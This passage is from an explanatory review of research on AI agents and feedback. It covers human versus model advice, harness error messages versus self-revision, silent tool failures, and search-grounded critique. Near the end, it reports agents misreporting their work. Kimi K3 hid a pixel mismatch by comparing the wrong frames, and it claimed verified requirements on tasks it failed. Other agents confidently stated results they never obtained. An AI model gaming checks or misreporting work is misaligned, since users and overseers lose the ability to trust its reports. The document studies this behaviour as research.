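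Olausson and colleagues also say that people were more willing to suggest large changes. Of the 80 human explanations, 23 did so, compared with 18 of GPT-4's. Among the plausible explanations, the shares were almost equal (29% for people and 27% for GPT-4), so this looks like a minor factor. Only two of the human explanations contained any Python or pseudocode, so people were not simply handing over the solution in code.

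People sometimes expressed doubt in their feedback, which GPT-4 never did. In one problem, the task was to find the cheapest way to station soldiers so that two kings' armies could not reach each other. GPT-4's program looked for the cheapest path between the armies. A participant wrote that it "appears to be" doing this, pointed out that guarding one path would leave others open, and suggested that the task probably needed a min-cut algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to divide a network in two. The advice was no less useful for the doubt, and a reader would have known to check it. It is unknown whether the doubt affected GPT-4's repairs.

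The paper refers to feedback from an experienced programmer, but 15 of the 16 participants were graduate students, and the other was a machine learning engineer. They also had more to work with than GPT-4, since each program came with the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations, and they were allowed to run the code and search online. Feedback from participants who did so combined environment signals with their own opinions. The study therefore shows how much better the explanations could have been, but not that human judgement alone accounts for the improvement.

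Olausson and colleagues did not record how long people spent, so the study does not show whether their help was worth the time. They also did not test help given in the middle of a run, or agents that decide for themselves when to ask. This three-way comparison does not seem to have been repeated on the models of 2026, so 1.58 is not a reliable estimate of the gap today.

### Tool results and advice in MINT

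The MINT benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests agents that use tools on 586 tasks, including maths and knowledge questions, programming problems and household chores in a text-only simulator. On each turn, the agent either runs Python code and reads the output or proposes an answer. It has at most five turns and two proposals. If the first proposal is wrong, a simulated user tells the agent only that it is wrong.

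Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of tools by running each model with limits of one to five turns and fitting a straight line to its success rates. GPT-3.5 solved 2.7% of the tasks with one turn, then 16.9%, 24.1%, 31.7% and 36.2% as the limit rose, and its fitted line has a slope of 8.2 percentage points per added turn. To measure the benefit of advice, they kept the limit at five turns and had GPT-4 play a helpful user who commented after each turn. GPT-3.5's success rate rose by 15.2 points, from 36.2% to 51.4%.

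Across the models, tools added 1 to 8 points per turn, while advice added 2 to 17 points in total by the end of a five-turn run. The two ranges therefore can't be compared directly. Going from one turn to five raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 33.5 points, more than twice what the advice added.

The total gains from tools and from advice measure different things. An extra turn gives the agent another tool result, but it can also let the agent propose another answer after a wrong one, so part of the "tool" gain comes from trying again. Wang and colleagues had also removed tasks that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns, which lowers that model's scores at low turn limits and makes them rise more steeply as the limit increases. The agent received advice in addition to tool results, so the 15.2 points measure what advice adds for an agent that can already run code. An agent without tools might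 gain more from advice, or might be unable to act on it.

Advice from a different model did not guarantee improvement. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the agent and changed the adviser. The table shows the difference between each adviser's own success rate and GPT-3.5's, and that adviser's effect on GPT-3.5, both in percentage points.

| Adviser | Adviser's success rate minus GPT-3.5's | Change in GPT-3.5's success rate |
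|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +33.3 | +15.2 |
| Code Llama 34B, instruct | −19.1 | +3.2 |
| Code Llama 34B, base | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Claude Instant 1 | +9.7 | +1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | −9.7 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (16k version) | +4.1 | −10.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | −18.3 | −14.0 |

The weakest solver in the table, the instruct version of Code Llama, gave slightly helpful advice, while advice from a model very similar to GPT-3.5 did a lot of harm. GPT-4 did not benefit from its own advice either, as its success rate fell from 69.5% to 68.8%. The only adviser much stronger than the agent was also the only one that helped a lot. Feedback from a stronger model may therefore need a wide gap in ability to be useful, though seven advisers and one agent are too few to establish how wide.

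Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4's advice with people's. They stopped 113 runs partway, added one comment from a person or from GPT-4, and let GPT-3.5 continue. It succeeded in 32.7% of cases after human comments and 33.6% after GPT-4's. This seems to contradict the repair experiment, in which people did far better.

In the repair experiment, GPT-4 had to explain failures on problems it had just got wrong itself, whereas in MINT it advised a weaker model on tasks it could usually solve. MINT's annotators took 96 seconds per comment on average, while participants in the repair experiment had about 12 minutes per program if they followed the instruction to spend an hour on five. Given how quickly MINT's annotators worked, it is not surprising that their comments did no better than GPT-4's.

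### When the adviser has the answer

An adviser can help because it understands the problem or because it has seen the answer. Only the first kind of help would be available in real use. If the advice in an experiment contains information from an answer key, the experiment will overstate how much an adviser without the key could help.

In the repair experiment, the explainers saw the expected output for one failed test but no reference solution. A person could still do much of the thinking for the model by recommending a min-cut algorithm, but this is ordinary expert help because that person would also know the algorithm in real use. MINT's standard setup also withheld the correct answer from GPT-4 when it wrote its comments.

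When Wang and colleagues then showed GPT-4 the answer, GPT-3.5's gain from GPT-4's advice rose from 13.4 to 16.9 points on reasoning tasks and from 9.6 to 18.4 points on programming. Almost half of the larger programming gain therefore came from the answer key. On household chores, the key made the advice worse, turning a gain of 24.6 points into a loss of 9.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 became confused when it compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence the agent had already departed from. An adviser may treat other good routes as mistakes if the reference solution describes only one.

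Two years later, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, deliberately gave the adviser the correct answer to make its advice as good as possible. They wanted to know how much good advice a model can use. They tested Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking, on tasks that included competition maths, trivia, graduate-level science questions and multiplication of five-digit numbers. After each wrong answer, the model saw its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, then tried again, for up to ten rounds. The procedure stopped as soon as an answer was right, so the models could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

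Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback: a statement that the answer was incorrect, an explanation of the error written by the solving model itself, and an explanation written by GPT-4.1 mini. Both models received the correct answer when writing their explanations, along with a full worked solution where the dataset had one. The solving model's explanation is therefore not self-feedback in the usual sense, because it draws on the answer key. Accuracy tended to be lowest with the bare statement, higher with the solving model's explanation, and highest with GPT-4.1 mini's.

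A filter removed the final answer from the advice, including the letter of the correct option and alternative spellings of a name. How well this keeps the advice from giving away the answer depends on the task. For five-digit multiplication, the worked solution splits each number in two, turning 19,365 × 12,534 into (19,000 + 365) × (12,000 + 534), and then gives the four partial products. Jiang and colleagues hid these products as well, because otherwise the solver would only have had to add them up. In a version with base-16 numbers, they hid only the final sum, so the advice still contained most of the multiplication, though the solver had to do an unfamiliar kind of addition.

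### Advice that changes nothing

The models improved a lot with this help but levelled off before they got every question right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 went from 108 correct answers out of 198 to 180. On the questions it almost never got right unaided, its accuracy rose from 3.4% to 81.0%. These gains don't show what ordinary expert advice would achieve, because the adviser had the answer key. The 18 questions that Llama 3.3 still got wrong are more informative, because the adviser's access to the answers should have made them easier.

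GPQA questions have four options, and the prompt listed every answer that had already failed. A solver that ignored all the advice but never repeated a rejected option would have answered all 198 questions correctly by its fourth attempt. Llama 3.3 fell short of this, so it did not make full use even of being told which answers were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tried to stop the models from repeating failed answers. Making the models' answers more random in each round helped very little. They had more success generating 25 answers, discarding any that had already failed and picking one of the rest. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below 100%, since the right answer may be missing from all 25.

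Another model, o4-mini, classified Claude 3.7's remaining failures by cause. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the dataset, to the model not following the feedback, and up to 31% to poor feedback. People who labelled a sample agreed with o4-mini in 96% of cases. The two categories can be hard to tell apart. In one example of resistance to feedback, Llama 4 Scout had answered that wheat was the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. GPT-4.1 mini advised it to look for the cereal that was the first target of efforts to raise yields, which gave it no reason to prefer rice to barley. Llama 4 Scout kept its answer, although it should have taken into account that it had been told the answer was wrong. Hiding the correct answer limits leakage but can also leave the adviser with nothing useful to add.

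In another example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4 because it assumed that the region of such points is a rectangle with sides half as long. After receiving feedback that slanting lines bound the region, the model replied that its understanding had changed, but it answered 1/4 again. The correct answer is 1/2. Across all models and tasks, the models responded that they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time. An agent's acknowledgement of a correction is therefore poor evidence that the agent will act on it.

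Jiang and colleagues link this resistance to confidence. They generated 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer and calculated the semantic entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where *pᵢ* is the probability of group *i*. If every answer agrees, *H* is 0. If two answers are equally likely, it is about 0.69. They then looked at the share of initial errors that feedback eventually corrected. This was close to zero where entropy was lowest and reached between 0.4 and 0.8 where it was higher.

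This result needs some care because the prompt for the 50 answers already contained the feedback. A model that ignores the feedback and repeats itself will have low entropy, so entropy partly measures the resistance it is meant to explain. Jiang and colleagues also measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its first answer. That measure predicted whether the first answer was right but had no consistent relation to how much feedback helped. Confident answers may well be harder to correct, but the evidence for using confidence to predict resistance in advance is weak.

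Two other possible explanations for the resistance to feedback also lacked support. Llama 3.3 was not consistently more resistant on questions about well-known people and topics, and harder multiplication problems did not produce more resistance. The models also got stuck on different problems. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed to solve, all three failed on only two. Of the 141 five-digit multiplication problems that at least one failed to solve, all three failed on only one. When a model has repeatedly failed to act on good feedback, giving the task to a different model might help more than explaining the error again.

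## Execution errors compared with a second look on the same tasks

Self-review and error messages have so far appeared in separate experiments, on different models and tasks. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) added them one after the other to the same agents on the same tasks, so we can compare what each one repairs and what its drawbacks are.

### The agents and the tasks

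The study used 1,872 test tasks from nine benchmarks. Four consist of factual questions. SimpleQA supplies no sources, SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, and Hotpot Context supplies several paragraphs that the model must combine. Hotpot FullWiki uses the same questions as Hotpot Context but gives the agent a Wikipedia search tool instead of the paragraphs. The other five cover spreadsheet editing (Spreadsheet), programming (BigCode), multiple-choice research mathematics (LiveMath) and two collections of workplace procedures (UCSB SOP and Amazon SOP).

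Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model they ran themselves, and three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Each model worked with no skill or with one of three skills, which are reusable instructions that the harness adds to the prompt. The skills, Direct, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, are named after the methods that produced them.

The harness had four levels, each adding one mechanism. The minimal harness used the benchmark's own prompt. The interface level added a standard format for answers and tool calls. The error-feedback level returned execution errors and allowed up to three retries. The revision level then had the model review its response or its whole run once and optionally change it. The model did not receive the correct answer or its pass/fail result at any level.

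What counted as an error depended on the benchmark. On SQuAD, the harness could only report that it had found no valid answer field and prompt the model again. On Hotpot FullWiki, it returned the search tool's message, for example that a page title did not exist. On Spreadsheet, it ran the model's code and reported any crash.

### What each addition bought

Six benchmarks have data on how many tokens (units of text) the models used, which gives 96 comparisons for each addition to the harness. Adding error feedback left median token use unchanged and never lowered a score by five points or more. Adding the revision increased token use by a median of 103% but raised the score by at least five points in only seven of the 96 comparisons.

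Error feedback made by far the largest difference on Amazon SOP, a long aircraft-inspection procedure. The average score rose from 40.5 to 82.7 out of 100. Of 2,400 matched runs, 1,070 improved and eight got worse. Part of the gain came from letting runs continue, because the harness without error feedback ended them at the first invalid action. Jin and colleagues attribute about half of the gain to clear substantive repairs, such as collecting the required readings before submitting a result. Up to 40% of the gain may only reflect answers that fit the expected fields better.

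The average effect was much smaller on the other benchmarks. The table reuses the rates *f* and *s* from earlier. Here, *f* is the share of failed runs that passed with error feedback, and *s* is the share of successful runs that failed with it.

| Benchmark | Failures that became successes (*f*) | Successes that became failures (*s*) | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 11.0% | 10.2% | +4.8 |
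| SQuAD | 21.5% | 1.3% | +4.1 |
| Hotpot FullWiki | 7.3% | 11.1% | +2.4 |
| UCSB SOP | 8.8% | 4.6% | +0.2 |
| Hotpot Context | 5.0% | 3.3% | +0.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.8% | 8.3% | −0.2 |
| LiveMath | 11.9% | 17.7% | −0.5 |

Chance contributes a good deal to these rates because the agents started each task afresh at each harness level. On SimpleQA, the harness intervened only if the answer field was invalid, yet 761 of 14,400 runs changed between right and wrong. Most of those changes were probably unrelated to feedback. The net change in score is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

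Jin and colleagues also measured the cost of both steps on five benchmarks, leaving out Amazon SOP. Error feedback raised the average score from 47.4 to 48.6 and the cost from $6.63 to $6.76 per 1,000 tasks. The revision then raised the score to 49.1 and the cost to $12.64. Each extra point cost roughly 11 cents per 1,000 tasks with error feedback and almost $12 with the revision, but the scores are too close for the ratio to be exact.

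The revision had one advantage on questions with supplied text. When Jin and colleagues credited any short response that contained the correct answer, regardless of format, the revision raised the Hotpot Context score from 74.0% to 76.8%, while error feedback left it almost unchanged at 74.2%. An error message about a missing field mostly changes how the model presents its answer, but a second look can change the answer itself.

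### The seven gains from revision

The seven comparisons in which the revision helped can be identified from the scores in Jin and colleagues' tables, though the paper does not list them. Values marked ≈ are calculated from averages and differences given elsewhere in the paper.

| Benchmark | Model | Skill | Error feedback only | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SOP | Qwen3.5-9B | none | 88.6 | ≈95.1 |
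| Amazon SOP | Qwen3.5-9B | Trace2Skill | 80.6 | 93.3 |
| Amazon SOP | Sonnet 5 | none | 58.9 | ≈87.7 |
| Amazon SOP | Sonnet 5 | SkillOpt | ≈61.5 | ≈79.9 |
| Amazon SOP | Sonnet 5 | Trace2Skill | 58.5 | 85.1 |
| Hotpot Context | Qwen3.5-9B | SkillOpt | 47.9 | 59.7 |
| SQuAD | GPT-5.6-sol | none | ≈63.1 | 68.3 |

Five of the seven are on Amazon SOP, where the revision was much more than a second look: the model wrote a reflection on its run, the harness reset the environment, and the agent carried out the whole procedure again. The study did not test a second attempt without a reflection, so some or all of the gain may come from trying again. The size of the Sonnet 5 gains is also somewhat uncertain, because the individual run records for the commercial models on this benchmark do not reproduce the scores in the main table.

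UCSB SOP used the same reset and second attempt, but it had no token records, so it is not among the 96 comparisons. On UCSB SOP, revision raised Qwen's score without a skill from 52.6 to about 59.2 but lowered its score with SkillOpt from 65.9 to about 62.8. Spreadsheet is also not among the 96. On that benchmark, the model saw a preview of its output or the execution error while revising, so Qwen's rise from 24.9 to 30.4 without a skill drew on an environment signal.

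On the five benchmarks that recorded tokens and had no reset, the revision helped in two of 80 comparisons. One was on SQuAD, where the gain barely reached five points. The other was on Hotpot Context, where the SkillOpt instructions had lowered Qwen's score and the revision brought it back to 59.7, the same as Qwen scored with error feedback and no skill. Removing the instructions would have achieved the same result with fewer tokens.

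GPT-5.6-sol did much worse with the same instructions on the same benchmark. The instructions led it to fill its answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts, and its score at the interface level fell from 62.0 to 13.6, although 74.1% of its responses still contained the correct answer. Error feedback did not help, because the answer field was present and well formed. The revision did not help either, and the score with both was 12.2.

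### Failures with and without a visible error

To find out which failures error feedback repairs, Jin and colleagues examined every run that Qwen failed at the interface level. They recorded whether each run contained an error signal, such as a missing answer field, an invalid action or a crash, before checking the result of the same task with error feedback. The table shows how often the task then succeeded.

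| Benchmark | Failures with an error signal | Rescued | Failures without one | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 798 | 76.9% | 597 | 1.3% |
| Hotpot Context | 52 | 63.5% | 1,595 | 1.8% |
| Hotpot FullWiki | 1,430 | 24.2% | 1,379 | 1.5% |
| Spreadsheet | 2,362 | 21.5% | 645 | 17.4% |
| UCSB SOP | 25 | 4.0% | 832 | 10.6% |
| BigCode | 377 | 3.2% | none | n/a |

The contrast on SQuAD is large, but 98.7% of the rescues there repaired the answer's format. Without a skill, Qwen's score rose from 36.6 to 78.6, while the share of its responses that contained the right answer went from 95.7% to 95.0%. Nearly all the responses already contained the right answer, but many didn't have it where the software could read it. Fixing this is useful in a working system, where another program may need the answer field, but it provides little evidence about whether error messages correct mistaken reasoning.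 The same applies to Hotpot Context, where a bad answer field was again the only error the harness could report.

Hotpot FullWiki is better evidence because its errors came from a tool the agent was using, but a large part of the effect comes from one skill, Direct. Its instructions led Qwen to issue malformed actions repeatedly until it ran out of turns, which cut Qwen's score to 3.9. When the harness returned each malformed action as an error, the score rose to 28.4. Qwen with Direct accounted for 221 rescues, around three fifths of the benchmark's total. Error feedback was very effective here, but bad instructions had caused many of the problems it fixed.

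Some mistakes produce no error for a harness to return. In the payment tasks in UCSB SOP, an agent made a payment although a precondition had not been met, and the payment went through without an error. If a procedure requires an identity check before any transfer, for example, but the software accepts a transfer without one, the agent sees the same confirmation as it would if it had done the check. SkillOpt's instructions told the agent to check the precondition and raised Qwen's score by 13 to 15 points whether or not the harness returned errors.

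Once a harness returns errors, most of the remaining failures give no visible signal. Jin and colleagues passed Qwen's tasks to a stronger model whenever a run ended in a visible error, a refusal to answer or an overlong answer. This caught only 11% of Qwen's failures and raised the average score by about one point. Most failures with a visible signal had already been retried.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar divide in six other models, using deliberately broken tools. Agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the detections were probably luck. Asking the agents to check after each call did not eliminate the difference. Noticing a problem also did not guarantee recovery. The models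 with extra reasoning changed their plans more often but recovered no better.

Silent failures can also lead agents to make false statements. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently giving a result it had never obtained. The agent went wrong when it first read the faulty data and accepted it, before retrying anything.

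### Visible errors that agents do not repair

A visible error is not enough if the message doesn't indicate what to change. On BigCode, 70% to 76% of Qwen's runs with error feedback exposed an error, but the model repaired at most 2% of them. Jin and colleagues attribute this to coarse test verdicts. BigCode contributed only 43 test tasks, and its scoring software was not fully comparable across models, so the exact rate matters less than the contrast with the format errors on SQuAD.

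Spreadsheet errors were easier to get past, but doing so often did not lead to a correct workbook. Without a skill, Qwen removed the immediate error in 65.2% of the runs where it responded to one, and 22.3% ended correctly. A script can stop crashing and still write the wrong totals, and the harness then has no error to return. This helps explain why a visible signal made so little difference on Spreadsheet. The gap of 4.1 points between failures with and without a signal had a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 8.1, so it could be close to zero.

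Agents sometimes repeat the action that produced an error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small models were to choose a call from four candidate actions, before it had failed and after the failure was in their record. The probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The paper argues that these models were not simply misreading the error message. If so, wording the message better would solve only part of the problem.

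A record of earlier errors can also help an agent recover. In runs with several errors, Duan and colleagues found that agents recovered from 56.8% of later errors overall, but from 76.0% when the earlier error was of the same type. An agent that has already solved a particular error may be able to reuse the solution. Some types of error are also easier to recover from, which would raise the same-type figure even if agents learned nothing during the run.

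### Feedback or another attempt

Jin and colleagues' error-feedback level combined the message with up to three retries, so its gains could come from either. As a partial check, they took tasks that Qwen had failed at the interface level with no skill, sorted them by cause of failure, and retried each in several ways. The table shows the average score on the new attempt, as a percentage.

| Cause of failure | Failed tasks | Same setup again | Error feedback | Trace2Skill instructions | GPT-5.6-sol instead |
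|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution or format | 428 | 4.3 | 33.5 | 18.4 | 48.2 |
| Procedure not followed | 53 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 37.7 |
| Missing knowledge | 267 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 65.5 |

For execution and format failures, error feedback did far better than rerunning the task. It had no advantage when the agent had skipped part of a procedure or did not know a fact. An agent can get missing facts from a search tool, but not from an error message about an answer field. Replacing Qwen with GPT-5.6-sol gave the highest score in every row, though this changes the agent instead of helping it recover.

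The fresh run gave Qwen only one extra attempt, while error feedback allowed three retries in the middle of a task. Jin and colleagues did not test the same retries without the error message. Such blind retries can work well for temporary faults, such as a brief overload, because the agent needs to send another request and an explanation of the fault adds little. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that blind retries did better than its own protective checks when a fault cleared within one or two calls.

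When Jin and colleagues sorted failures by cause, they could assign a cause to only 56.5% of those they considered. One of them checked a sample of the causes taken from logs and error records. The precise cause was often disputed, but the broad kind of remedy matched in 51 of the 63 cases that could be settled.

The analysis of visible and silent failures used only Qwen, with its reasoning mode switched off. Some of the findings extend to larger models. For example, GPT-5.6-sol without a skill rose from 57.1 to 100 on Amazon SOP when the harness returned errors. A stricter count across all four models included only failures with a visible error that the agent could act on and correct locally. With error feedback, agents recovered from 27.1% of these failures on Hotpot FullWiki and two of 149 on Spreadsheet. The differences between kinds of task therefore persist, but the size of the gap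 between visible and silent failures for a strong model remains unclear.

### A time limit that produced an error message

Harnesses differ in which failures they make visible. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several harnesses and compared the records of individual tasks. In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to move a text box to the left side of an image. It wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP kept waiting for more input.

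In a harness called PI, commands had no default time limit, and Kimi had not set one. One command never returned, so Kimi received no further information, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image.

In another harness, openJiuwen, Kimi's first two attempts with GIMP crashed. It read the errors, simplified its script and moved it into a file. The next attempt hung in the same way as the one in PI, but openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out that the script had no command to quit GIMP, found that the image had already been saved, and checked it pixel by pixel. It finished the task correctly in 11 minutes.

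The timeout message did not mention the missing command, and Kimi found the cause itself. GIMP had also happened to save the image before it hung. The two harnesses differ in other ways, and each result comes from a single run, so this pair cannot show how much time limits help on average. But the problem was not rare, since 34 runs in PI ended stuck in a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra was less exposed to this problem because it set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI.

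A harness can also test results that look normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes a check for databases that ignore a filter without reporting an error. If an agent requests the number of orders from France, the harness can also request the number that were not from France. The two counts should add up to the total, and if they don't, at least one of them is wrong. With faults in a quarter of the calls, a system built on such checks gave wrong answers 3.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% with no protection. This was partly because the system left some tasks unanswered, answering only 67% of them.

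Prompting the agent to recheck its work was less effective. Before Kimi finished a task, openJiuwen prompted it to recheck every requirement. The prompt appeared in 54 of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read. Kimi failed 45 of the 63 tasks, and in 35 of those failures it wrote in its final report that it had verified every requirement.

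One of these tasks was to design a game console chip whose video output matched a reference image exactly. Kimi couldn't access the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare against. After several real repairs, a small mismatch remained. Kimi made it disappear by comparing frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own model. When openJiuwen prompted Kimi to check again, it used seven more turns on the same comparison and again reported a perfect match. The grader, which had the reference image, found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

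## Search results and invented facts

An agent that states a wrong fact usually gets no error signal. If it gives the wrong year for a treaty, it can discover the mistake only by comparing its answer with a source. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when a model presents it as fact without support in its evidence or in the world. Most of the evidence supports the common claim that grounding, which means giving the model outside material to base its answer on, reduces hallucination, while self-review does not. But search causes errors of its own, and a model's doubts about its answers can be useful even though they contain no new facts.

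### Searching between thoughts

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text the model writes for its own use, such as a plan or a date it has picked out of a page. Thoughts and actions both add to the record of the run, but a thought doesn't affect the environment, so only an action produces an observation from outside. In the tests on factual questions, the model had three actions. It could search for a Wikipedia page by name, which returned the first five sentences, or a list of similar titles if the page didn't exist. It could also find the next sentence on a page containing a given phrase, or submit an answer. Yao and colleagues kept this search tool weak so that the model had to work out what to look for.

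The model was Google's PaLM-540B, and its prompt contained six handwritten example runs. For comparison, the same model answered from memory, reasoning step by step, with the actions and observations removed from the examples. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 wrong answers from each method and labelled the causes by hand.

| Cause of failure | Reasoning from memory | Reasoning with search |
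|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error | 16% | 47% |
| Search found nothing useful | n/a | 23% |
| Acceptable answer that did not match the reference | 28% | 29% |

Search did not make the model more accurate on these questions. It got 27.4% exactly right with search and 29.4% from memory. Invented facts or reasoning caused errors in roughly 40% of the answers from memory and almost none of those with search, but reasoning errors rose from about 11% of all questions to 34% with search. In one frequent reasoning error, the agent kept repeating the same thought and action. The agent also went wrong after unhelpful search results and had trouble rephrasing its query.

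With only 50 failures per method, the true share could be as high as about 6% even when the count is zero. The hand labels also covered 50 correct answers from each method. Of these, 14% of the answers from memory and 6% of the answers with search relied on invented facts or reasoning, so the accuracy figures do not show the full benefit of search.

Accuracy did improve on FEVER, from 56.3% when the model answered from memory to 60.9% with search. The model has to mark each FEVER claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. True and false claims can differ in a small detail, so a rough memory of the subject is often not enough.

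The best FEVER score, 64.6%, came from combining the two methods. The model answered 21 times from memory, and the agent searched only if no answer got at least half the votes. Voting alone scored 60.4%. Disagreement among the model's answers was evidently a useful sign that it needed to search.

This experiment compares search with no search. Neither method included a review of the finished answer, so the labels cannot show whether self-review would also have removed the invented facts.

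### Placebo thoughts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned why ReAct works. They used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and changed only the example runs in the prompt. The original ReAct agent had succeeded in up to 71% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 45% for an agent that acted without writing thoughts.

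In one version, Verma and colleagues replaced the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. The success rate rose from 27.6% to 30.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 23.3% to 36.6% for GPT-4, so the content of the thoughts did not seem to matter much for these models. It did matter for Claude 3 Opus, whose rate fell from 56.6% to 30.0%. In another version, both examples showed a different household task from the agent's, and no model succeeded in more than 6.6% of tasks. The researchers conclude that the agents were mostly imitating examples that closely resembled the task.

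This is a strong objection to the claim that interleaved thoughts make a model better at planning. It is a weaker objection to the hallucination counts, because Verma and colleagues kept the simulator's observations in every version of the prompt and did not test factual questions. But the six examples in the HotpotQA prompt also came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the drop from 56% to 0% might be smaller if the examples were less similar to the questions.

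### The same critique with and without search

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison missing from the ReAct experiment. A model first answers from memory. It is then asked what is wrong with the answer, and it searches Google for the question and for its proposed answer. It reads up to 400 characters from the top page for each query, writes a critique and revises the answer. The cycle runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer no longer changes.

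In the version without tools, the prompt stays the same, but the model writes the "evidence" that the search engine would have returned. The table gives ChatGPT's F1 scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference. The last column gives the scores of a ReAct agent that used the same search tool from the start.

| Dataset | First answer | Critique without search | Critique with search | Search from the start |
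|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 50.2 |

In these tests, most or all of the benefit of critique came from the search results. The average gain was 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. For text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, critique added 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. Llama-2-70B gained 6.3 points with search and lost 0.7 without it.

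Kamoi and colleagues objected that in methods like this one, the first answer could have used search too. The last column helps answer this objection, because searching from the start did worse than answering from memory and checking afterwards. On TriviaQA, it even did worse than answering from memory without checking, probably because ChatGPT already knew many of the answers and the short search results led it away from them. Extra attempts don't explain the gains either, since a majority vote over ten answers from memory scored below critique with search on all three datasets, though by only 0.4 points on TriviaQA.

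Gou and colleagues also labelled a sample of HotpotQA errors by hand. Hallucination accounted for 36% of the errors in the first answers and 7% after critique with search. The remaining hallucinations occurred when the search found nothing useful or the model misread the results. Refusals to answer for lack of evidence rose from 2% to 12% of errors, but a refusal is better for a user than an invented answer. In another 10% of the errors after critique, the method had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

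Automatic scoring can make a correction look better than it is. In one example, a model had to name the screenwriter of *Evolution* who co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. It answered David Diamond, then searched and changed its answer to David Weissman, which matched the reference answer. Gou and colleagues present this as the correction of a false answer. But according to the search results, Diamond and Weissman worked together on both films, so the first answer was just as good.

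### How well a model can judge its own facts

Gou and colleagues also measured how well ChatGPT could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Without search, 54.0% of its true-or-false verdicts on its own HotpotQA answers were correct. Rejecting every answer would have done better, at 59.1%, because only 40.9% of the answers were right. With search, 76.5% of its verdicts were correct.

Besides asking the model for a verdict, Gou and colleagues measured its confidence by sampling 20 answers per question and counting how many agreed with its main answer. They scored each method by the chance that it would give a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On HotpotQA, agreement and critique with search both scored 0.831. Critique with search did better on AmbigNQ (0.810 against 0.760) and TriviaQA (0.818 against 0.745).

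Agreement among a model's repeated answers can help show whether to trust them, so the model has some way to detect when it is inventing facts. Yao and colleagues' best FEVER method used agreement in this way. But when the answers disagree, the model still needs to find the right one.

### Supplying the missing facts

In their study of harnesses, Jin and colleagues tested several ways to help a small model with facts it did not know. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the study's 300 SimpleQA questions, which come without sources. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and, in the last column, left unanswered.

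| Help given to the model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 (5.0%) | 263 | 22 |
| Facts from its own training questions | 19 (6.3%) | 251 | 30 |
| Instruction to admit ignorance | 6 (2.0%) | 45 | 249 |
| Same instruction, with search on request | 180 (60.0%) | 54 | 66 |
| Search results with every question | 216 (72.0%) | 34 | 50 |
| Notes from the source pages | 130 (43.3%) | 96 | 74 |
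| Same notes, cut to a shorter length | 39 (13.0%) | 44 | 217 |

The "training questions" were 90 other SimpleQA questions with their correct answers, which the agent could use to write its own instructions. They barely helped with the test questions. Notes from the relevant source pages helped much more, although they contained no questions or answers and were added to the prompt in the same way. Cutting those notes to the length of the training facts removed most of the benefit. The benefit depended on whether the prompt contained the needed fact.

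The wider study also tested self-review on the same 300 questions. When Qwen, a small model, reviewed its answers with no new information, its score rose from 4.7% to 5.0%. The score of GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, rose from 68.0% to 68.8%. With search results attached to every question, Qwen scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6-sol did from memory.

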